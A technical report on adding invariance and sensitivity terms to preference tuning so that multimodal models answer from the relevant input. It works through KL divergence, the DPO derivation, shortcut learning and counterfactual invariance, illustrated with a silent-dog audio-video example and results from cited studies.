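# Invariance and sensitivity terms in preference tuning: training a model to use relevant inputs and ignore irrelevant ones

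## Preference tuning and the two tests

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, label the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable. The labels don't show which part of the input an answer came from. This matters once a model takes in pictures and sound as well as text, because it can reach a right answer from the wrong part of its input. Developers can add invariance and sensitivity terms to the training objective to try to prevent this. These terms compare the model's output on an input with its output on a copy in which one part has changed.

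Suppose a video shows a dog but its soundtrack contains no barking, and a user asks the model whether it hears barking. The correct answer is "no", but the model may well answer "yes" because dogs and barking mostly appeared together in its training videos. It would also answer "yes" if the dog had barked, and be right, so scoring it on ordinary videos would not reveal the problem.

Errors of this kind were common enough in 2024 that two research groups built benchmarks around them. In *AVHBench*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) call it "video-driven audio hallucination" when a visible but silent object leads a model to report a sound. Their benchmark has 2,290 questions on whether an object is making a sound, and in half of them the object is on screen and silent. In *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) describe a clip very close to the dog case. A person plans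 a woodworking project with a hammer in sight, the soundtrack holds only speech and birdsong, and a model can wrongly infer the sound of hammering. When they gradually blurred the video and left the soundtrack unchanged, the probability of the false "yes" fell and that of the correct "no" rose, so the picture must have been driving the answer, at least in that clip. Their benchmark results suggest that the problem was not limited to that clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly denied only 36.5% of absent sounds when the picture suggested them, compared with 86.5% of absent objects when the soundtrack suggested them.

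### The two tests in words

The relevant input is the part of the input that should determine the answer, which in the dog case is the soundtrack. An irrelevant input is a part that should make no difference to the answer, here the picture. Which part is relevant depends on the question as well as the recording. If the user asks whether a dog is visible, the picture becomes relevant and the soundtrack irrelevant. A swapped input is a copy of the original with one part replaced, masked or corrupted and the rest unchanged.

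The invariance test replaces an irrelevant input and checks that the answer stays the same. If the video of the dog is replaced with footage of an empty street and the soundtrack is kept, the model should still answer "no". The sensitivity test replaces the relevant input, which should change the answer. The model should answer "yes" when the video of the dog is paired with a soundtrack that contains real barking. The invariance test is an informal version of counterfactual invariance, a concept from causal inference. *MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) builds both tests into the training of models that take audio, video and text.

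The sensitivity test assumes that the swap changes the correct answer. If the question is whether a dog can be heard barking, replacing birdsong with traffic changes the relevant input, but "no" is still the correct answer. Irrelevance is also often a matter of degree. Chaubey and colleagues point out that barking in the soundtrack can help confirm that a dog is on screen, which would be useful in a dark or blurred video. Calling an input irrelevant is therefore partly a decision by whoever prepares the training data.

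### Measuring the change in nats

Training on these tests requires a number for how far the output has moved. A language model's output is a probability distribution over possible answers, and the usual measure of how one distribution $P$ differs from another distribution $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers $y$ drawn from $P$, of how much more probable each answer is under $P$ than under $Q$, on a logarithmic scale. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In a counterfactual KL term, $P$ is the model's output distribution on the original input and $Q$ is its output distribution on the swapped input.

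Suppose, with invented figures, that the model can only answer "yes" or "no" about the silent dog, and that before training it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. With the dog swapped out of the picture, the probability of "yes" drops to 0.20. The divergence is

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.20} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.80} \approx 0.877 - 0.294 \approx 0.58 \text{ nats.}$$

Swapping real barking into the soundtrack instead raises the probability of "yes" only to 0.75, and the same calculation gives about 0.006 nats. The table compares these figures with those for the same model after successful training.

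| Input | P("yes") before | KL from original | P("yes") after | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: dog, no bark | 0.70 | – | 0.05 | – |
| Picture swapped: no dog, no bark | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Soundtrack swapped: dog, real barking | 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Before training, swapping the picture changes the output about ninety times as much as swapping the soundtrack, although the question is about sound. After training, swapping the soundtrack has the larger effect. An invariance term penalises the divergence in the middle row, and a sensitivity term rewards the divergence in the bottom row.

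KL divergence has two properties that affect what such terms do. It is not symmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the 1.99 nats in the bottom row to 2.38. It also has no upper limit, so a term that rewards divergence can keep pushing the model towards extreme confidence long after the answer is right. For example, if the trained model answered "yes" to real barking with probability 0.99 instead of 0.90, the divergence would roughly double, to 4.18 nats, although the answer would hardly differ in practice.

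### Why neither test is enough alone

A model that answers "no" to every question passes the invariance test perfectly, because swapping the picture doesn't change its output and the divergence is zero. It also gives the correct answer about the silent dog. But it fails the sensitivity test, because the divergence is also zero when the soundtrack is swapped.

Some real models gave nearly the same answer every time, more often "yes" than "no". Leng and colleagues scored questions about present and absent sounds separately. On clips where the picture was the likely source of error, GroundingGPT, an open-source model, confirmed 99.5% of the sounds that were present but denied only 1.0% of those that were absent. Reka Core, a commercial model, favored "no" and confirmed only 35.6% of the sounds that were present. A model that always said "no" would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up entirely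 of clips of silent dogs.

Suppose that whenever anything in the input changes, a model resets its probability of "yes" at random to either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal chance. Replacing the silence with real barking flips the output half the time, and each flip measures 2.65 nats. The average is about 1.3 nats, which looks good on the sensitivity test. Swapping the picture also gives an average of 1.3 nats, so the model fails the invariance test.

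A model can pass both tests and still be wrong every time. If it answered "yes" to silence and "no" to barking, whatever the picture, it would be invariant to the irrelevant input and highly sensitive to the relevant one, but every answer would be wrong. KL divergence measures how much the output changes, not whether the change makes it more accurate. Preference tuning therefore relies on the labelled answers to show the model which answer is right.

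### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). For a model with several kinds of input, $x$ includes all of them, here the video, the soundtrack and the question. In the dog example, the chosen answer would be "no" and the rejected answer "yes".

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

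$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the probability that the labeller prefers the higher-reward answer is 0.73, and if they differ by 3, it is 0.95. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt.

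In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, developers first fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. The penalty is included because a fitted reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without it, training could lead the model to produce odd answers that happen to score well, or collapse its output onto a single high-scoring answer. This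 KL divergence compares two models on one input, whereas a counterfactual KL term compares the outputs of one model on two inputs. Both kinds can appear in the same objective.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of

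$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, except that the latter quantities do not sum to one over all answers. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them a proper distribution, $\pi^*$. The expression then equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, at

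$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best model is thus the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. In the silent dog example, suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and the reward for "no" is higher by 0.38. With $\beta = 0.1$, a typical setting, the odds of "no" against "yes" increase by a factor of $e^{3.8}$, or about 45, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 1.46 and the probability of "yes" falls only to 0.61.

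With two possible answers, $Z(x)$ has two terms and anyone can compute it. For free text it has a term for every answer the model could write, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. $Z(x)$ depends on the input and not on the answer, so if both answers belong to the same input, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ occurs once in each reward and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute directly. Putting the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the observed labels as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

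$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

Each logarithm inside the square brackets is a log-ratio, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer under one model and one input. The whole quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is still present implicitly through the reference model.

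For the silent dog, the reference model's log-ratio is $\ln(0.30/0.70)$, or −0.85. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero at first. Once the probability of "yes" has fallen to 0.05, the trained model's log-ratio is 2.94, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.38, equal to the reward gap above. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This factor is 0.50 at the start and 0.41 at a margin of 0.38, and it approaches zero as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or only just correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

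In its creators' own tests, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaced. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries written by people. It preferred the DPO model's summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison used only text, so it could not test which sense, such as sight or hearing, an answer came from.

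It does arise for the dog, and the DPO loss has no term that addresses it. Every probability in the loss is conditional on the same $x$. The loss on the silent-dog pair falls by the same amount whether the model has begun to use the soundtrack or has only become more likely to say "no" to questions about sound. Adding pairs with barking dogs and "yes" as the chosen answer would penalize a model that always says "no", but the loss would still never compare the model's outputs on two versions of one recording, which both tests require. Simply attaching the chosen answer to an input $x$ and the rejected answer to its swapped copy $x'$ does not work either, because the two rewards then contain different constants. This leaves a remainder of $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log Z(x')$ in the margin, which takes as much computation to estimate as before.

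## Shortcuts, spurious correlation and what each test can detect

The DPO loss does not show whether a model has begun to use the soundtrack. Any loss that scores one answer to one input at a time has this weakness, and researchers working on image and text classifiers ran into it well before preference tuning. The invariance and sensitivity tests come from their work, as does most of what is known about how such tests fail.

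### Rules that agree on the training data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted shape.

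Training could not have ruled this out, because it minimises an average over the training examples:

$$L(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This formula depends on the rule $f$ only through its outputs on the $n$ training inputs. If the shape rule and the location rule give the same outputs on all of them, they have exactly the same loss. Neither more pictures of the same kind nor a test set from the same source would distinguish them. The network learns whichever rule is easier for it to learn, which depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

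In practice, a few training examples usually contradict the shortcut. Suppose the picture suggests the wrong answer about barking in 20 of 1,000 clips. A model that uses only the picture still gets the other 980 right, so training does little to change it.

A model can even score higher on average by using the shortcut. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses a test in which a classifier must say whether a handwritten digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, while the digit's colour matches the label 90% of the time. A perfect reader of digits would therefore score 75% on the training data, and a rule based only on colour would score 90%. An ordinary classifier scored 83.2% on such data but 27.3% when the researchers reversed the colours, so it had relied mostly on colour.

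The link between colour and label is a spurious correlation, an association that does not come from what the task is about. Natural data contain many of them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its prediction on how common pneumonia was there. No formula can identify a spurious correlation from the training data alone, so a person has to decide what the model should ignore. For example, cows do mostly stand on grass, and a developer sorting holiday photographs might want a model to use the grass.

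### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from such a decision. They write $Z$ for the information that should not influence the prediction, and $X(z)$ for the input that would have arisen if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

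$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z',$$

except possibly on inputs that have probability zero. In the dog case, $Z$ is what the picture shows, and $X(\text{dog})$ and $X(\text{street})$ are the same recording with different footage. For a model that outputs probabilities, the condition holds exactly when the counterfactual KL term is zero on every such pair.

Ordinary datasets do not contain both versions of a recording, so Veitch and colleagues ask what invariance would imply for data in which each input occurs once. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. Whether that part is statistically related to $Z$ depends on the causal structure behind the data, and Veitch and colleagues derive a condition for each of three structures. In the table, $Y$ is the label and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

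| How the data arise | Example | Condition that an invariant predictor meets |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the input | A critic's star rating shapes the review; $Z$ is the film's genre | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The input shapes the label, and a hidden cause affects both $Z$ and the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; $Z$ is its sentiment, and the type of product affects sentiment and votes | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
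| The input shapes the label, and the collectors kept examples according to $Z$ and the label | The same votes, but the dataset leaves out some combinations of sentiment and vote | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, if the association is purely spurious |

The condition $f(X) \perp Z$ means that the predictions have the same distribution for every value of $Z$. Adding "$\mid Y$" restricts the comparison to examples with the same label.

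For the film reviews, the comparison has to hold the rating fixed. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, and enthusiastic wording would then be correlated with romantic comedies. Because the difference in ratings produces this correlation, it disappears among reviews with the same number of stars.

With the helpfulness votes, holding the label fixed would create a correlation between sentiment and writing quality, even if the two are unrelated overall. Suppose that book buyers write upbeat reviews and also vote generously. An upbeat review that still got few votes was probably badly written, so sentiment would help predict writing quality among reviews with few votes.

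Veitch and colleagues turned the conditions into penalties on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. They added these penalties while fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to classify text. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that the altered forms correlated with the review score. They then reversed this signal in each review and counted how often the predicted score changed. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared with at least 2.8% with the other penalty. In a separate experiment on predicting product category, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. A developer who used these conditions without knowing how the data arose could therefore make a model more sensitive to irrelevant words.

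The dog case fits none of the three rows of the table. A person who labels a clip for barking listens to the soundtrack, so the input affects the label. But dogs cause both the picture of a dog and the sound of barking, so the soundtrack is correlated with the picture. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of dependence as the main limitation of their theory.

Suppose that 80% of clips showing a dog contain barking, compared with 5% of clips without one. A model that detects barking perfectly from the audio will answer "yes" to 80% of the first group and 5% of the second. Its answers correlate with the picture, although changing the picture would not alter any of them. A penalty that pushed the two rates together would make this model less accurate.

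### What pairs detect that statistics miss

A model can also meet every condition in the table and still depend on $Z$. Suppose that half of all clips were filmed indoors, whether or not they contain a dog or barking. A model answers "yes" when a dog is visible or the clip was filmed indoors, but not both. It says "yes" to half the clips with a visible dog and half of those without, whether or not there is barking. Its answers are therefore independent of whether a dog is visible, both overall and with the label held fixed, but removing the dog from any clip reverses the answer.

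The invariance test would find this immediately. Veitch and colleagues explain that invariance is a property of individual inputs, whereas independence is a property of distributions. The conditions in the table are therefore necessary but not sufficient for invariance. They add that independence can also hold because some values of $Z$ never occurred in the training data, in which case we can't tell from that data how the model would respond to them.

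Swapped pairs avoid both problems with the dog case because they compare two versions of one recording. It doesn't matter how often dogs bark in the dataset, and dependence can't cancel out across clips. But somebody has to make the swapped inputs. That is easy when picture and sound are separate tracks, but it is much harder to change the genre of a film review and leave the rest of the text as it would have been. This difficulty is why Veitch and colleagues looked for conditions that need no pairs.

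### Paired tests in classifiers

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a classifier on paired inputs with a term much like a modern invariance term. The classifier judged whether online comments were toxic. An ordinary version gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%, because the word "gay" occurred often in comments that people had labelled toxic. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, swaps one identity term for another and penalises the change in the model's logit $g$, the log-odds that it assigns to "toxic":

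$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

Here $x'$ is the comment with the identity term swapped, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Garg and colleagues trained the model on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the swaps and holding back 12 others. They measured the average change in predicted toxicity when they swapped terms in short non-toxic comments from another forum.

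| Method | Change on trained terms | Change on held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Swapped comments added as training data | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Adding the swapped comments as extra examples, with their labels unchanged, had far less effect than penalising the difference directly, which is good evidence for a separate loss term. The penalty almost eliminated the effect of the identity words used in training but, as the last column shows, removed only about a sixth of the effect of the others. The classifier had mostly learned to ignore particular words rather than identity in general.

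Logit pairing tests only invariance. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) provides an early counterpart for sensitivity. Its task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69% on a standard test set, so it must have used cues in the hypothesis's wording.

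The remedy was to add examples in which one sentence was revised to change the correct label. The same hypothesis then appeared with two different labels, depending on the premise, so its wording alone could no longer determine the answer. The hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy fell to 44% when it was trained on the originals and revisions together, as intended, because the shortcut had become much less useful.

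Models that read both sentences gained from the revisions. With 8,300 original examples for training, accuracy was 77.8% on original test examples and 44.6% on examples with a revised premise. A training set of the same size that included revised examples lowered the first figure to 73.5% and raised the second to 64.6%. Training on 500,000 original examples, about sixty times as many, raised accuracy on the original test to 90.4% but reached only 54.3% on revised premises, less than the smaller set with revisions. The loss had no invariance or sensitivity term, and the revisions were used only as labelled examples that contradicted the shortcut.

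In 2020, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz combined invariance and sensitivity tests for models that answer questions about images. They called the edits that should leave the answer unchanged "invariant" and those that should change it "covariant".

### When invariance goes too far

An invariance term does harm when the swapped part of the input is relevant. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. They found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught and the strongly penalised one missed, and only 20 for which the reverse was true. In 27 of the 83, they judged that the swap should have changed the label.

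The penalty was restricted to non-toxic comments to preserve the classifier's sensitivity to identity terms in toxic ones, but that sensitivity still fell. Swapping identity terms in toxic comments changed the ordinary classifier's prediction by 0.241 on average, compared with 0.029 for the classifier trained with the restricted penalty. Training had made the network's internal representations of different identity terms nearly identical, and the network used those same representations for toxic comments. The same risk exists in principle for a model that answers questions about both sight and sound. A term that trains it to ignore the picture when the question is about a dog's barking could weaken its use of the picture when the question is about the dog's appearance.

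A model can also become too invariant without an invariance term in its training. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers whose decision depends on a single predictive pixel, and note that modern models can be invariant to nearly everything a person would use to recognise an image. Such a model would do very well on most invariance tests.

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) measured the drawbacks of an invariance penalty when the chosen invariance is correct. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits that had been rotated or shifted, leaving out the nines because a rotated nine looks like a six. One group of networks was simply trained on transformed copies of the digits. A second group also had a penalty on the squared difference between the logits before and after the transformation, and a third had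 the invariance built into the first layer.

| Method | Accuracy, rotated digits | Accuracy, shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed copies only | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Transformed copies and penalty | 87.9% | 93.1% |
| Invariance built in | 94.6% | 96.6% |

The penalty made the networks far more invariant but less accurate. Invariance itself can't have caused the loss of accuracy, since the networks with built-in invariance were exactly invariant and the most accurate of all. The penalised networks had become invariant by responding less to changes of any kind. Moskalev and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the largest effect that a small change to the input could have on the output, which was considerably smaller in the penalised networks. The same was true when they used a KL divergence instead of the squared difference.

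They support the measurement with a short proof for a network with a single linear layer, $h(x) = Wx$. Let $\epsilon = x - Gx$ be the difference between an input and its transformed copy $Gx$. If training minimises only the penalty, the weights after time $t$ are

$$W(t) = W(0)\,\exp(-\epsilon\epsilon^{\top} t)$$

The network's response in the direction of $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero, and its response in all other directions is unchanged. The largest response can therefore never grow, as the paper proves. This is weaker than a general loss of sensitivity, because one pair reduces the response in only one direction. With thousands of images, though, the differences point in very many directions, and the penalty can reduce the response in most of the directions the network uses. A sensitivity term could counter this by rewarding the model for continuing to respond to the relevant input.

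The loss might be smaller in other settings. Moskalev and colleagues deliberately set the penalty high enough to make the networks almost perfectly invariant, and a weaker penalty might have caused less of a loss. Their networks had 230,000 parameters and only 10,000 training images. A large, extensively pretrained model may be better able to ignore one thing without losing another, but they did not test this.

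### Which distance to penalise

The counterfactual terms in this report use KL divergence, whereas Garg and colleagues penalised a difference in logits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared several such measures on image classifiers in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*. They changed the texture, rotation or contrast of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and penalised the distance between a network's outputs on the original and changed versions of each image. The table gives average accuracy over all versions of the images.

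| Images and change | No penalty | Squared distance between logits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, texture | 99.3% | 99.1% | 9.8% |
| Digits, rotation | 97.8% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| Digits, contrast | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Photographs, texture | 65.3% | 65.5% | 58.7% |
| Photographs, rotation | 68.4% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Photographs, contrast | 73.7% | 77.2% | 33.2% |

KL divergence came last in every row, by a little for rotated digits and by a lot elsewhere. For rotated photographs, the network trained with the KL penalty was more invariant than the one trained with the squared-distance penalty, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a separate invariance test compared with 0.85, but it was much less accurate. Moskalev and colleagues found the same trade-off.

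The 9.8% for digits with changed texture is the accuracy of guessing and exactly the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so the network probably gave the same answer for every image, like the model that answers "no" to every question about sound. This is strange because Wang and colleagues report trying nine strengths for each penalty, from 0.0001 to 10,000, and keeping the best. At 0.0001 the penalty should hardly matter, and the network should have come close to the 99.3% it reached without one. Wang and colleagues don't analyze the result, but a numerical failure in training seems a more likely explanation than a flaw in KL divergence itself.

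Even without that row, the comparison is a reason not to assume that KL divergence is the best choice just because it is familiar. KL terms might not do as badly in preference tuning, though, because the model can already perform the task when the terms are added, and the penalty that ties it to a reference model discourages it from collapsing onto one answer.

### Locating the shortcut automatically

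In every case so far, someone has named the part of the input that should not matter. Pal and colleagues try to avoid this step. They train an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and they encourage it to represent different properties, such as colour and shape, at different positions, or axes, in the list. For each axis $j$ they compute $v_j$, the strength of its correlation with the label, and they assume that the axis with the strongest correlation carries the shortcut.

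The method then adds random noise to every axis in proportion to $v_j$ and penalises the change in the classifier's output. For small noise, this part of the loss is approximately

$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} \right\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise and the derivative measures how strongly the output $f$ responds to axis $z_j$. This is an invariance term whose strength varies with the suspicion attached to each axis.

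On the coloured digits, the axis with the highest correlation did control colour. When colour matched the label in all the training data, an ordinary classifier scored 100% on similar data and 0% with the colours reversed, while the new method scored 70.8% and 70.3%. Adding equal noise to all axes did not help, so finding the right axis was essential. When colour was uninformative and so offered no shortcut, the new method did worse than an ordinary classifier, scoring 68.8% against 74.4%.

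Results on photographs were mixed. In one test, models had to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and Pal and colleagues trained them only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. They report accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model handled worst. Their method reached 31.0% and ordinary training 23.9%, both well below the 50% expected from random guessing. They attribute the poor result to the background being spread over the whole image, which makes it hard to confine to a few axes. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, their method raised worst-case accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9%.

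The larger difficulty is the assumption that the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does. This holds by construction for the coloured digits when the colours match the labels often enough, because a quarter of the labels contradict the shape. It is false in the dog case. Barking in the soundtrack completely determines the correct answer, so an axis for barking would have the highest possible correlation, and the method would add the most noise to the one feature the model should use. Developers of audiovisual models are better off using their existing knowledge that a question about sound concerns the soundtrack.

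### What swapping one input at a time misses

Knowing which input is relevant helps less when the answer depends on two inputs jointly. Suppose each clip shows a dog or a cat and contains barking or meowing, and the question is whether the sound fits the picture. Changing one input reverses the answer, and changing both restores it, which is an exclusive-or pattern. The last column of the table shows a model that has learned only to recognise a barking dog.

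| Picture | Sound | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Barking | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | Meowing | No | No |
| Cat | Barking | No | No |
| Cat | Meowing | Yes | No |

Swapping either the picture or the sound in a clip of a barking dog gives the second or third row. The model changes its answer correctly in both cases, so it passes both sensitivity tests. Its mistake is in the fourth row, which requires swapping both the picture and the sound. A training set that contains only barking dogs and single swaps from them can't expose this mistake, but the labelled answers will expose it if the set also contains clips of meowing cats.

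An invariance term would miss the problem and could also make the model worse. If all four combinations of picture and sound are equally common, the correct answer is "yes" half the time for each picture and each sound. A developer who looked at one input at a time would find no correlation with the answer and might call both inputs irrelevant. A model that became invariant to the picture could then do no better than 50% accuracy.

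Swapping one input at a time also fails to detect redundant cues. Suppose a silent clip shows a dog and has the caption "barking dog", and a model asked whether barking is audible answers "yes" if it finds either cue. Removing only the dog or only the caption doesn't change the answer, so the divergence is zero both times, although the answer comes entirely from irrelevant inputs. The sensitivity test would reveal the problem here, because adding real barking wouldn't change the answer either.

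The strength of the evidence also matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model adds up evidence as log-odds of "yes". A clearly silent soundtrack contributes −4, and a faint, ambiguous noise contributes 0. A visible dog adds 1, and its absence subtracts 1.

| Soundtrack | P("yes") with dog | P("yes") without dog | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly silent | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.05 nats |
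| Faint noise | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 nats |

The picture shifts the log-odds by 2 in both rows, so a penalty on logits would be the same for both. The KL divergence is almost nine times as large in the bottom row, and the more probable answer changes only in that row. If 95% of the sampled clips have clear soundtracks, the average divergence is 0.07 nats, which looks harmless, yet the picture determines the answer whenever the sound is faint. A model that used the picture only when the soundtrack was unclear would show no divergence on clear clips.

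Whether this reliance is a fault depends on whether the user wants the best guess or a report of what is on the soundtrack.

A failure on an invariance test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. A single clear failure on a well-made pair proves that the model uses the irrelevant input at least sometimes. A pass applies only to pairs like those in the sample. If the answer changes on none of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, one can be 95% confident that it would change on fewer than about 0.3% of pairs made the same way. That figure does not extend to other replacements, as Garg and colleagues showed with held-out identity terms, nor to fainter recordings or changes in two inputs at once.

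Passing the sensitivity test shows that the swap changed the model's output, but the model may have been responding to signs of editing rather than to the changed content.

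## Preference pairs that differ in the input

The DPO loss can fall even when the model doesn't use the picture or the soundtrack at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, found signs that this happens in practice. They used DPO to tune Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. They tested the models on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions on which GPT-4 grades a model's answers from zero to six. The original model scored 2.11 and the version tuned with images scored 2.28. The version tuned without images did about as well as that, or slightly better.

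Whatever DPO taught the model here, the questions and answers alone were enough to teach it. To see how, write $m$ for the image and $q$ for the question, and split the log-ratio into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi(y_l\mid m,q)} = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid q)}{\pi(y_l\mid q)} + \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi(y_w\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid m,q)}{\pi(y_l\mid q)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the language prior, the preference the model would have from the text alone. The bracketed term is what the image adds. DPO rewards only their sum, so training can raise either one. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about models that read microscope slides of tissue. The question alone can be enough to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the loss can fall without the model reading the tissue.

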